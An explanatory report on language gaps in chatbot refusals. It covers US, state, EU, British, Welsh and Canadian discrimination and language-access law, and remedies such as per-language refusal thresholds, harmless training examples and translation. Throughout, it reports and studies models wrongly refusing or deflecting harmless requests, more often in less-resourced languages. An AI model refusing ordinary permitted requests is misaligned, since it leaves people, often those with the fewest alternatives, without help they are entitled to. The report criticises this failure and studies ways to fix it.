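Intentional discrimination is still unlawful, and the department accepts that unequal outcomes can help to prove it, but proof is difficult. Under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a defendant must have acted because of the harm to a group, not merely known about it. A county would not be liable just because it learned that its chatbot refused requests more often in Spanish and did nothing, but it probably would be if it made the chatbot stricter in Spanish because it suspected Spanish speakers of fraud.

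An executive order also cannot repeal a statute. Title VII, the employment law behind *Griggs*, has expressly covered disparate impact since 1991, and workers and job applicants can still sue under it. If an employer required applicants to use a chatbot that refused ordinary questions in Spanish, Title VII might apply.

### State law in December 2026

Section 11135 of California's Government Code prohibits discrimination in programmes that the state runs or funds. Its regulations cover discriminatory effects as well as intent, and define ethnic group identification to include linguistic characteristics. Individuals can sue under this law for a court order, but not for damages. A resident refused help by a state-funded benefits chatbot would therefore avoid two of the main obstacles under Title VI. She would still have to prove the discriminatory effect, and the law does not cover a private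 chatbot unconnected to a state programme.

The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025, five days after the federal repeal. They apply to private businesses as well as public bodies, and cover employment, housing, lending, contracting and places of public accommodation, according to Sheppard Mullin's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules*. The state presents the rules as a statement of existing law, not as new liability, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD* (2025).

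The New Jersey proposal also linked language to national origin. Epstein Becker Green's *Clearing Up Confusion* reports that the proposal's examples included English-only rules at work. A bank or landlord whose chatbot refused harmless questions more often in Spanish than in English would be an obvious target for a claim. It is less clear whether a general-purpose chatbot is a "place of public accommodation".

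Colorado came closest to naming the problem directly. The Colorado General Assembly's *SB205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful differential treatment or impact based on "limited proficiency in the English language". The act would have required companies to take steps against such discrimination, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, and the state replaced the act in May.

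The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, healthcare and public benefits. It imposes no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and it mentions limited English proficiency only in its requirement for accessible notices.

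The new act would not cover most refusals by chatbots. It excludes systems that answer consumers' questions, provided nobody intends or markets them for such decisions and their terms of use prohibit that use. It also excludes content moderation and customer service triage. The act therefore probably doesn't cover a chatbot that refuses to explain an appeal, but it could cover software that rejects benefit applications written in Hausa. Even then, those who must comply are described as a "person doing business in Colorado", and it is unclear whether that includes a state agency.

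Enforcement of the new act is also uncertain. LawFuel, a legal news site, reported in June that a court stay in a lawsuit by xAI, the developer of Grok, covered the new act as well as the old one. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was still suspended. The state's detailed rules were in draft at a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), commenting on that draft for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least a year to comply after the final rules appear.

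These state laws also face federal pressure. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed treating undisclosed steering of an AI system's outputs as potentially deceptive. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the proposal includes steering under pressure from state law and cites Colorado's rules on disparate impact. The privacy group EPIC (2026) replied that obeying a state law is not deception and that the FTC has no authority to override such laws. Reducing wrongful refusals seems unlikely to be a target either way, because it gives users more of what they asked for.

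### Indirect discrimination in the EU and Britain

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits neutral practices that put people of a given racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. It covers public and private services, including housing, education and healthcare. Language is not a protected characteristic in the directive, but the EU's Court of Justice treats it as one of several features that can mark an ethnic group.

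*Jyske Finans* (2017) shows the limit of this approach. A Danish lender asked a customer born in Bosnia and Herzegovina for extra identification because his driving licence gave a birthplace outside the EU and neighbouring free-trade countries. The Court found no direct or indirect ethnic discrimination. Country of birth alone did not establish ethnic origin, and the customer had to show that the practice disadvantaged a particular ethnic group, not just people born abroad in general.

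A claim on behalf of everyone who uses a less-resourced language would probably fail, because Estonian and Hausa speakers do not share an ethnic origin. Roma customers would have a better case if a bank's chatbot kept refusing their questions in Romani, because they could name one ethnic group and show how the practice affected it.

The Equality Act 2010, which applies in Great Britain, has a similar test. Its definition of race includes ethnic and national origins, and its rules cover service providers and public functions. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority and older civil servants had lower pass rates in a promotion test, and nobody could explain why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the difference, but did have to show that the test put their group, and them individually, at a disadvantage. This would help someone challenging a chatbot,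 because she could show that it refused her group more often without proving how safety tuning caused the difference.

The European test is also more favourable to the person suing on the question of less harmful alternatives. The provider has to show that its practice is necessary, which usually means explaining why a suggested alternative would not be enough. Under the American test, the person suing has to prove that such an alternative exists.

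International human rights law does list language as a protected ground. Wisniak (2025), writing for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, cites Article 2 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids distinctions based on language in the rights the covenant protects. The covenant binds states, while companies have only a responsibility under UN principles to respect human rights. A user therefore could not normally sue a developer under the covenant.

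### Who could be liable

Several organisations may contribute to one refusal, and the law treats them differently.

| Organisation | What it controls | Where it is most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Public body | The choice of chatbot and whether staff remain available | California's law on state programmes, or the Equality Act |
| Deploying company | Standing instructions, filters and the languages on offer | New Jersey's rules, European services law, or Title VII if it is an employer |
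| Developer | Training and testing | Laws on services, if it offers the chatbot directly to the public |

A public body usually keeps its duties when it buys a system from someone else. Title VI, for instance, applies to the organisation that receives federal money, so a county is a much more likely defendant than a developer that only supplies it with the model.

In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a US federal judge allowed a job applicant to pursue disparate impact claims against a company whose software screens candidates for employers. The judge accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if it performed their traditional task of rejecting applicants. The ruling was preliminary and concerned hiring, not language or chatbots. It would help a claim against a supplier whose system makes decisions for its customers, but would be much less help against one whose model only answers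 questions.

Colorado's new act divides responsibility more explicitly. If a covered system contributes to discrimination under the state's existing laws, courts must decide how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended or advertised. A contract cannot make one party pay for the other's discrimination. Developers must also disclose known limitations, so a county that ignored a warning about untested languages would probably bear more of the fault.

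### Arguments over applying the doctrine to models

The case for using disparate impact is that refusal gaps usually arise unintentionally, so a law that required proof of intent would miss almost every example. Wisniak argues that content moderation by language models can be neutral in form but disproportionately burden particular groups, and cites a warning from the UN human rights office's technology project that poor performance in less-resourced languages can itself be discrimination. Moderating posts is different from answering questions, but both can depend on a filter that works badly in some languages.

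Models are also easier to test than employers. A researcher can send the same question in two languages thousands of times, but nobody can rerun a hiring round with different applicants. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black and colleagues argue that developers can often build several similarly accurate models that affect groups differently, and should have a duty to look for the less discriminatory ones. Neuwinger and colleagues found wide differences between models, which fits this argument, though those models differ in many ways besides their safety tuning.

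The doctrine might not achieve much. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that employers could often defend a biased model by showing that it predicts job performance. A chatbot provider might similarly defend almost any filter by showing that it blocks some harmful requests. This defence would be weaker if courts asked what the extra refusals in each language achieved.

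The Justice Department objects on constitutional grounds that liability for effects encourages organisations to classify people by race. This objection has less force here because a developer can correct a Spanish refusal threshold using only the language of the request, without knowing anyone's ancestry. The reasoning in *Soberal-Perez* that makes it harder to base a discrimination claim on language also makes a remedy based on language easier to defend.

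A more practical objection is that disparate impact law developed around decisions such as hiring, and many refusals have much smaller consequences. If every gap could lead to a lawsuit, a developer might drop support for a language instead of improving it. That is a good reason to limit liability to important services, as Colorado has tried to do. But Colorado's limit is too narrow here, because people can lose a benefit when a chatbot won't explain how to claim it, even if the chatbot never decides who is eligible.

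## What do public services owe people who use another language?

What public services owe depends on the country and the language. Welsh councils must treat Welsh no less favourably than English, and Canada's federal government must offer services of equal quality in English and French. American services that receive federal money have had a looser duty to help people who speak little English, whatever their own language. The federal government weakened that duty in 2025 and 2026. Most less-resourced languages have no official status anywhere, so many of the people whom chatbots serve worst also have the weakest claim to better service.

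### A duty to provide a service

Language access is the duty of a public body to serve people in a language they can use. A ban on discrimination instead concerns whether the body treats some groups worse than others. Suppose a benefits office's chatbot answers 90% of harmless questions in English and 60% in Hausa. If the office switches the chatbot off for everyone, the difference disappears, and a discrimination claim probably does too. But a Hausa speaker still can't find out how to claim her benefit, and a duty of language access would require the office to help her.

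A person relying on such a duty usually needs less evidence than someone claiming disparate impact, who needs figures about a whole group. For example, someone who wrote to the European Commission in Maltese and got a reply in another language needs only the two letters.

Some of these duties depend on need and others on the status of the language. The American duty covers people with limited English. In Wales, Canada and the EU institutions, the law names particular languages, and people may use them even if they are fluent in another. A Welsh speaker in Cardiff can therefore insist on Welsh even if she is fluent in English, while a Hausa speaker who knows no English has no such right under the same law. She may still get an interpreter through equality law or health service policy.

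### The American four-factor test

President Clinton's Executive Order 13166 (2000) required federal agencies to identify what language help people needed to use their services and to build systems to provide it (Slator, *Trump Designates English US' Only Official Language, Revokes Language Access Order*). Agencies that funded other bodies, such as state benefits offices and hospitals, also had to explain to those bodies what Title VI, the ban on discrimination in federally funded programmes, required for people with limited English.

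The Department of Justice's guidance of 2002 told funded bodies to weigh four factors:

1. how many people with limited English the programme serves or is likely to meet
2. how often they come into contact with it
3. how important the programme is to their lives
4. what resources the body has and what the help would cost

Suppose a county office that pays food benefits has 4,000 eligible residents who speak mainly Spanish and 60 who speak mainly Wolof. The benefit matters equally to both groups, but the other three factors favour Spanish. The office could reasonably translate its forms into Spanish and use a telephone interpreter for Wolof.

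The guidance also gave a numerical rule for written translation. The department would treat it as strong evidence of compliance if an office translated its vital documents for every language group that included at least 5% of the people it served or 1,000 people, whichever was smaller. In the example, Spanish speakers meet that threshold but Wolof speakers don't. An office could therefore meet the test while providing a lower standard of service in smaller languages, and the test didn't require a chatbot to work equally well in every language.

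### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14224* (2025) made English the official language of the United States on 1 March and revoked the Clinton order. It expressly let agency heads decide whether to keep offering services in other languages. The Department of Justice withdrew its 2002 guidance, including the four-factor test, on 21 March.

The Department of Justice went further in July 2025. In *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), the Attorney General encouraged agencies to consider which programmes they could lawfully run only in English. She argued that language is not interchangeable with national origin, so treating people differently by language violates Title VI only when it is a cover for intentional discrimination. The department also suspended LEP.gov, the government's website on language access.

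The Attorney General had promised new guidance within 180 days, but it did not appear until 12 November 2026. "Agencies should strive to operate solely in English," the Justice Department wrote (Political Wire, *Justice Department Tells Agencies to Move to English-Only*, 2026). It also encouraged agencies to phase out multilingual materials (Hindustan Times, *Trump administration directs federal agencies to move to English-only, ditch foreign-language materials*, 2026). The guidance is open for public comment until 11 January (Williams, *DOJ Publishes Memo About English as the Official Language*, 2026), so the department may still revise it.

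The 2025 order and memo are addressed to federal agencies, and the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* argues that they therefore leave the duties of state and local bodies unchanged. That is right about the statute, but a state office that ignores Amharic speakers now has much less reason to expect a federal investigation. The Department of Homeland Security withdrew its own guidance for funded bodies in July 2026. Ten days later the health department deleted disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports.

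Both departments still acknowledge that funded bodies may have to provide language help. When the Justice Department withdrew the 2002 guidance, its *Notice of Rescission of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients* (2025) reminded these bodies that denying such help "can be evidence of discrimination". The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Rescission of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients* (2026) is vaguer, saying only that language assistance "may be required under certain circumstances". Neither notice explains what those circumstances are, as the withdrawn guidance was meant to do.

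The shift to English could also increase the use of AI. The July 2025 memo encourages agencies to consider AI and machine translation as a cheaper way to communicate with people who have limited English. It also recommends that translated information carry a note that the English version is authoritative. Only people reading other languages receive this blanket hedge, and those who most need to check the English version are the least able to read it.

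### Human review in health care

Health services have a more specific duty under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010. It covers health programmes that receive federal money, as well as Medicare's operations and the federal and state insurance marketplaces (National Health Law Program, 2024). The regulation in force on 20 July 2026 requires services to take "reasonable steps to provide meaningful access" to each person with limited English (eCFR, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*). Language help must be free, accurate and timely, and services cannot require patients to bring their own interpreter.

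The regulation permits machine translation but requires a qualified human translator to review it when the text is critical to someone's rights, benefits or access, when accuracy is essential, or when the source is complex, technical or not literal. A letter ending someone's health coverage would clearly need review, while a notice about parking probably wouldn't.

This rule is harder to apply to a chatbot. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'* reports that the health department defined machine translation as automated, instant translation between languages. A chatbot that translates an English answer into Vietnamese fits that definition, but one that writes in Vietnamese from the start may not be translating anything. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* concludes that the framework does not make clear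 whether it covers AI.

It would be odd if a service could avoid human review by skipping the English draft, since the patient faces the same risk either way. The general requirement to provide accurate help applies in both cases. But nobody can review a live reply before the patient reads it, so the safest design for important questions is a set of answers that translators have already approved. This would prevent many errors, though the chatbot would still have to interpret the question well enough to choose the right answer.

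The health department justified human review by citing studies that found high error rates in machine translation. Those studies tested older systems, but they also found large differences between languages. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira et al., 2021), volunteers checked 400 translations of hospital discharge instructions. Google Translate kept the overall meaning in 94% of the Spanish translations, 67.5% of the Farsi and 55% of the Armenian. A hospital that tested only Spanish could have concluded that review was unnecessary.

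### What language barriers do to patients

About 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). About half of the adults in this group report facing at least one language barrier in health care.

The best-known evidence that such barriers injure people comes from *Language Proficiency and Adverse Events in US Hospitals* (Divi, Koss and colleagues, 2007). Over seven months in 2005, the researchers collected reports from six hospitals of adverse events, meaning incidents in which care harmed or could have harmed a patient.

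| | Patients with limited English | English-speaking patients |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse events that caused physical harm | 49.1% | 29.5% |
| Of those, events with at least moderate temporary harm | 46.8% | 24.4% |
| Adverse events that involved communication errors | 52.4% | 35.9% |

The study compared incidents rather than patients, so it doesn't show how much more likely patients with limited English were to suffer one. Some of the difference could also come from reporting. If patients with limited English complained less about minor incidents, their recorded incidents would be more serious on average. Even so, the higher share of communication errors is consistent with language contributing to the harm.

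Hospital errors differ from chatbot errors, and there seems to be no comparable study of patients who relied on a chatbot. The closest parallel among chatbot errors is probably a deflection or a fluent wrong answer that the patient doesn't recognise as one.

### Wales: no less favourable than English

The Welsh Language (Wales) Measure 2011 gave Welsh official status and created a Welsh Language Commissioner, who can require public bodies to meet detailed standards. The standards for councils date from 2015. A council's web pages must be available and fully functional in Welsh, and its website must not treat Welsh less favourably than English. Similar standards apply to apps and self-service machines. The standards don't mention chatbots, but a chatbot on a council's website would be hard to exclude from them.

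The comparison applies in only one direction, so a chatbot that refused more harmless questions in English than in Welsh would not break the standard. Llama-3.1-8B originally showed this pattern in Neuwinger and colleagues' 60-language test, but after further safety tuning it refused harmless requests more than twice as often in Welsh as in English. A council using that model could have gone from apparent compliance to a probable breach because of an update meant to make the chatbot safer. The Welsh figures are uncertain and the prompts were nothing like questions to a council, but the result is still a good reason to repeat the test after every update.

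Refusal rates alone wouldn't show whether the council complied. A chatbot that seldom refuses in Welsh but often gives irrelevant answers still treats Welsh less favourably, because "fully functional" presumably means that people can get their questions answered.

The Commissioner can investigate complaints, order a body to fix a failure and impose a penalty of up to £5,000. Paying the penalty might well cost a council less than improving its chatbot, so the power to order a fix matters more. Bodies can also challenge a standard as unreasonable or disproportionate. An older system of Welsh language schemes covers benefits that the UK government runs directly, so two benefits offices in the same Welsh town can have different duties.

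### Canada: services of equal quality

Canada's constitution gives English and French equal status in federal institutions. Members of the public can use either language with an institution's head office and with other offices where demand is significant. A federal chatbot normally serves the whole country from a central website, so it would probably have to work in both languages.

In *DesRochers v. Canada (Industry)* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada held that equality is substantive, meaning that identical services may not be enough if English and French speakers have different needs. A group that promoted businesses among French speakers in part of Ontario had complained that a federally funded development agency served them poorly. Equality in an economic development programme might mean involving French speakers in its design, but for a factual question about a benefit deadline, the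 same answer in both languages should be enough.

The Court, which dismissed the appeal, also said that equality does not guarantee a minimum standard, so a service can be equally poor in English and French and still comply. A chatbot that wrongly refused 30% of questions in both languages would meet the equality test, although it would serve everyone badly.

Cost is a weaker excuse in Canada than it was under the American four-factor test. In *R. v. Beaulac* (1999), a case about a murder defendant's right to a trial in his own official language, the Supreme Court of Canada held that administrative inconvenience is not a relevant factor. The same reasoning suggests that a department could not use the cost of testing to justify leaving a French chatbot untested.

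### The European Union: an answer in the same language

EU citizens can write to the Union's main institutions in any of the 24 languages of its treaties and receive an answer in the same language. These include Irish and Maltese, although Joshi and colleagues put both in a low-resource class. The right is therefore unusually valuable to speakers of the less-resourced languages it covers.

The right concerns the language of the answer more than its quality. If a citizen asked a chatbot on the European Commission's website a question in Maltese and it refused in English, the reply would clearly fall short. That could easily happen with GPT-OSS-20B, which Krasnodębska and colleagues found almost always refused in English, whatever language the user wrote in. Whether a refusal in Maltese would also fall short is less clear, and a reply in good Maltese that misses the question is arguably no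 answer at all. It is also unsettled whether typing into a chatbot counts as writing to an institution.

The right doesn't extend to national benefits offices, which follow their own countries' laws. It also doesn't cover everything the EU does. In *Kik v OHIM* (2003), the Court of Justice accepted that the EU's trade mark office could use only five languages in some proceedings, and held that citizens have no general right to receive, in their own language, every document that affects their interests.

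Olofsson (2025), in *When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down*, points out that the EU's AI Act does not require developers to report or guarantee performance in the languages of the people affected, except in limited consumer cases. A public body that buys a chatbot would have to ask for performance figures for those languages itself.

### One question under five standards

Suppose a woman asks an official chatbot whether taking a part-time job will affect her benefits. In the majority language, the chatbot explains the income limit and how to report the change. In her language, it either refuses to discuss her finances or lists job vacancies. The table shows how the standards would probably apply.

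| Service and language | Is this a breach? | Would transferring her to a person cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agency outside health care, Spanish | Probably not, under current federal policy | There may be no breach to cure |
| US state office for Medicaid (health coverage for people on low incomes), Amharic | Yes, if she has no other free, accurate and timely help | Yes, if a qualified interpreter is available promptly |
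| Welsh council, Welsh | Probably, if such failures are more common in Welsh | Only if Welsh speakers get help as easily as English speakers |
| Canadian federal department, French | Probably, if the French service is worse | Only if the service as a whole is then equal |
| European Commission, Maltese | Yes, if no proper answer in Maltese follows | Yes, if the person answers in Maltese |

The cause of the failure makes almost no difference in any row. Whether safety tuning made the chatbot refuse or weak comprehension made it list vacancies, she has not received the service. This is a practical advantage over disparate impact law, under which she might have to identify the practice that caused the failure.

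### When a person takes over

Transferring someone to a human works well under standards based on need, because the office only has to get them a usable answer. The Illinois Department of Human Services' *Language Assistance Services* describes a typical arrangement, in which staff can add an interpreter to a telephone call at no charge. The department has information in more than 100 languages, and requests for new written translations may take at least two weeks. An interpreted call would probably answer a question about a part-time job in time, but someone who waits two weeks for a translated letter could lose the chance to appeal.

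Under the Welsh and Canadian standards, speed and convenience are part of the comparison. If English speakers get an answer in ten seconds at midnight and Welsh speakers have to wait until Monday morning to telephone, the Welsh service is worse even if the answer is perfect. The council could defend itself more easily if it also sent English speakers to the telephone for the same kind of question.

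Services also have to make sure the transfer happens. A chatbot can easily offer one whenever it refuses, but it usually can't detect when it has misunderstood. In Akinode and colleagues' tests, refusals made up 79% of failures to answer harmless prompts in English, but only 46% in Yorùbá, where deflections were more common. If only refusals triggered a transfer, 21% of the people the chatbot failed in English would not get one, compared with 54% in Yorùbá. The numbers would differ for benefits questions, but the problem would remain wherever deflections are common. A permanent button for reaching a person, labelled in the user's language, would let people transfer even when the chatbot doesn't detect its mistake.

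The person who takes over also needs the right skills. *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (Flores and colleagues, 2012) analysed 57 recorded visits by Spanish-speaking families to two children's emergency departments. With professional interpreters, 12% of interpreting errors could have affected the patient's health. The share was 22% with untrained interpreters, such as relatives, about the same as the 20% with no interpreter. Section 1557 bars health services from relying on children or unqualified adults to interpret, except in narrow circumstances. Yet *What the New U.S. Civil Rights Language Access Report Means for Healthcare* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes the use of family members, including children, as a recurring problem.

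### Failures in public services so far

Public bodies already use AI to serve people in several languages, and some of the failures have been basic. In early 2026 the Associated Press reported on an automated telephone line at Washington State's Department of Licensing. For months, callers who chose Spanish had heard an AI voice speaking English with a strong Spanish accent, a fault that a single test call by a Spanish speaker would have revealed. The system did not refuse to help these callers, but it gave them nothing they could use, which is a kind of deflection.

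Translation can also stop because of a contract problem, whatever the quality of the model. The US National Weather Service had replaced slower human translation with AI software from a company called Lilt. When the contract lapsed in April 2025, the service stopped issuing translated forecasts and warnings for several weeks, while those in English continued. A public body that relies on one supplier for all its translation can therefore lose every language except English at once.

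Neither case involved a safety refusal. Olofsson writes that public chatbots routinely misinterpret questions in lower-resource languages and can mislead people about benefits and rights, but she names no service. Well-documented cases of an official chatbot refusing a question in one language and answering it in another are hard to find. Their scarcity is weak evidence that such refusals are rare, because a resident normally sees only her own conversation and has no reason to suspect that someone else got a better reply.

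### Languages without legal status

A few languages with little data, such as Irish, Maltese and Greenlandic, have strong legal standing. Nunavut, a Canadian territory, gives the Inuit language official status alongside English and French. Speakers of these languages can demand a service that current AI systems may struggle to provide, so an office may have to keep human staff for them.

Official status doesn't always give people a right to be served in their language. South Africa's constitution makes Zulu an official language but requires the national government and each provincial government to use at least two official languages, so a government can comply without using Zulu. Nigeria's constitution allows its National Assembly to work in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá once "adequate arrangements" exist, but this doesn't give people a right to have questions about public services answered in any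 of those languages.

Laws that name languages usually protect migrants least, because they seldom list migrants' languages. A duty based on need can protect them better. New York State, for example, requires its agencies to translate important documents into the 12 languages most common among residents with limited English. These have included Haitian Creole and Yiddish, which have much less digital text than Spanish. But any such list leaves out the smallest communities, as the old federal threshold of 1,000 people did.

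Legal duties to publish in a language can also affect how well AI systems work in it. Canada's parliament must publish its debates in English and French, and researchers used those records to build some of the first statistical translation systems. Legal duties also lead EU institutions to produce large amounts of translated text in Irish and Maltese. A government with no duty to publish in Wolof or Hausa produces little such text, which makes it harder to build a chatbot in those languages for its own offices.

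## How can the difference be reduced without worse service for others?

Developers can reduce the difference by improving service in the worst-served languages, through better training data, separate refusal thresholds, translation or help from a person. Refusing more requests in the best-served language also reduces the difference, but it helps nobody. Capping failures in every language is therefore a better target than eliminating the gap. No method tested so far works in every language, and most have reduced harmful answers much more convincingly than wrongful refusals.

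### Equality, priority or a guaranteed minimum

Levelling down means reaching equality by making the better-served group worse off and nobody better off. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit used the idea to challenge the view that inequality is bad in itself. That view implies that blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, because it would remove the inequality between them and blind people, and many people find this implication absurd.

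An egalitarian can answer that people's welfare matters too, so blinding the sighted would still be worse overall. Parfit (2012) replied that a theory can give the right verdict and still be wrong about what makes an outcome better. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection. The dispute matters little for a developer, since hardly anyone on either side thinks levelling down is a good policy overall.

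Under Parfit's alternative, the Priority View, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how well off other people are. Similarly, people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

A third principle, sufficiency, requires only that everyone has enough. Crisp (2003) objects in *Equality, priority, and compassion* that the Priority View can favour small benefits to people who are well off over substantial benefits to others. Sufficiency avoids this by giving special weight only to people below a minimum.

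Suppose a chatbot wrongly refuses 4% of harmless requests in English and 12% in Hausa, and receives 1,000 harmless requests in each language. Its developer has the resources for only one of three policies.

| Policy | English | Hausa | Gap (points) | Wrongful refusals in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: make English as cautious as Hausa | 12% | 12% | 0 | 240 |
| B: retrain mainly on Hausa | 6% | 8% | 2 | 140 |
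| C: retrain on both languages | 1% | 10% | 9 | 110 |

If equality is the only goal, policy A is best, although no Hausa speaker gains from it. Under policy B, 20 fewer Hausa speakers are refused than under policy C, but 50 more English speakers are. If the worst off have priority, B is therefore better than C when a refusal to a Hausa speaker counts more than 2.5 times as much as one to an English speaker. If the rule is that no language's refusal rate may exceed 10%, both B and C are allowed, and C is better because it has the fewest refusals.

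The Priority View gives more weight to refusals that affect people who are worse off overall, but refusal rates don't measure how well off people are. GPT-5.2 answered fewer harmless prompts in English than in African languages, but English speakers can usually find the answer elsewhere. Someone who reads only Hausa has fewer alternatives, so the Priority View might still favour improving the Hausa service.

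### How fairness software levels down

Standard methods can lead developers towards policy A, even though few would choose it deliberately. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes an imaginary screening tool that misses more future lung cancers in Black patients than in white ones. Its developers can flag more borderline Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains, they can close it by reclassifying some white patients as low-risk, but the tool then misses more cancers without helping any Black patient.

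Developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness measure. Changing the decisions a model is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such decisions, so the most accurate way to close a gap is to improve results for one group and worsen them for the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both. Applied to refusals, the same procedure would make a model start refusing harmless English questions that look slightly suspicious.

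Their remedy is a "minimum rate constraint", a level of performance that every group must reach. For refusals, the constraint could be a maximum over-refusal rate of 10% in every language. A developer gains nothing under this rule by making English worse. The rule still permits a loss in English if improving another language requires it, as in policy B.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes be a useful protest. When a lawsuit sought to stop same-sex couples from marrying in Benton County, Oregon, the county suspended all marriage licences until the courts settled the matter. A developer could similarly hold back an English release until the Hausa version meets a minimum standard. This would give the developer a commercial reason to fix the Hausa version, but English speakers would have to wait, so anything longer than a short delay is hard to justify.

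### Training on harmless examples too

The most direct fix is to add harmless examples to the safety data in each language, ideally ones that differ only slightly from harmful requests, so that an alarming word alone no longer predicts a refusal.

Neuwinger and colleagues tuned Apertus-8B and Olmo-3-7B on data that included short harmless requests, only some of them translated. Apertus-8B then wrongly refused fewer requests in both English and other languages, but Olmo-3-7B became much more cautious outside English. Translating all of the short harmless requests would be an obvious next test.

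Many safety datasets leave out harmless requests that a model should answer. In the 12-language European set built by Krasnodębska and colleagues, the preferred answer is always a refusal. Training on it reduced general knowledge only slightly, with the larger model's average score on a multilingual exam falling from 73.0% to 72.7%. But exam questions seldom resemble harmful requests, so the score doesn't measure whether the model became too cautious.

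A developer may not need examples in every language. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the smaller model to refuse using only Czech examples, it answered 1.2% of harmful requests in Czech, 3.9% in Polish and 6.1% in Slovak, but 16.1% in Lithuanian and 18.8% in Latvian. Examples in one language from each family might therefore provide much of the benefit. The researchers did not test whether examples of harmless requests also carry over between related languages.

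The main risk is that some training requests labeled harmless are actually harmful. Human raters disputed many of the "harmless" labels on Neuwinger and colleagues' test prompts, and the training data came from the same template method. Training a model to answer harmful requests would reduce over-refusal by increasing under-refusal. Native speakers therefore need to check the harmless examples at least as carefully as the harmful ones.

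### A separate threshold for each language

A system that scores requests for harm can use a different refusal threshold in each language. This requires no retraining and few labelled examples.

The next table describes an invented filter that scores requests from 0 to 1. In English, harmless requests average 0.30 and harmful ones 0.70. In language A, both averages are 0.10 higher. In language B, harmless requests average 0.20 and harmful ones 0.55. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10.

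| Language and threshold | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| English, 0.50 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| A, shared threshold of 0.50 | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| A, own threshold of 0.60 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| B, shared threshold of 0.50 | 0.1% | 30.9% |
| B, own threshold of 0.375 | 4.0% | 4.0% |

In language A, a separate threshold removes most wrongful refusals and changes nothing for English speakers, though the system answers a few more harmful requests. In language B, a separate threshold adds wrongful refusals, but the system answers far fewer harmful requests. No threshold in language B can match English on both wrongful refusals and harmful answers, because the scores for harmful and harmless requests are closer together than in English.

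*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* reports lower harm scores for less-resourced languages, so they probably resemble B more closely. If so, separate thresholds would often increase refusals for their speakers. Better protection may justify that increase, but a developer shouldn't present it as a fix for over-refusal.

The same score can be different evidence in different languages, which is a reason to use separate thresholds even though they treat groups differently. With separate thresholds, two people could send the same request, get the same score, and receive an answer in only one language. But in the example, a score of 0.45 is about seven times as common among harmless requests as among harmful ones in English, while in language B it is about 14 times as common among harmful ones. A shared threshold doesn't account for this difference, so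 it treats speakers of the two languages equally only in a formal sense. Mittelstadt and colleagues also rely on a separate adjustment for each group to reach their minimum rates.

The objection is stronger when a developer picks a threshold without evidence from the language, or because it distrusts the people who speak it. The system also has to identify the language before it can apply the threshold, which is difficult when a message is short or mixes two languages.

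### Translating the request first

A system can translate a request into a language it handles well, answer it there and translate the answer back. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested this using English as the intermediate language. With the smaller models, the translated answers in lower-resource European languages were more fluent and correct than direct answers, but the larger models gained little. The test used only 50 prompts per language, relied on another model to grade the answers, and did not measure over-refusal.

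Translation greatly reduced false refusals in a study of "detoxification", the harmless task of rewriting hateful text politely. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini wrongly refused 11.78% of English inputs from one dataset. The rate fell to 1.09% when they used a separate system to translate the inputs into Chinese, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them, and translated the results back into English.

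These rates include replies that did the rewriting but added moral advice, so some of the improvement comes from less lecturing. The detour may also have lost some meaning. The final texts scored 0.35 against the originals on a similarity measure where 1 means identical. A polite rewrite should differ from an insult, but Im and colleagues give no score for direct rewrites, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the detour.

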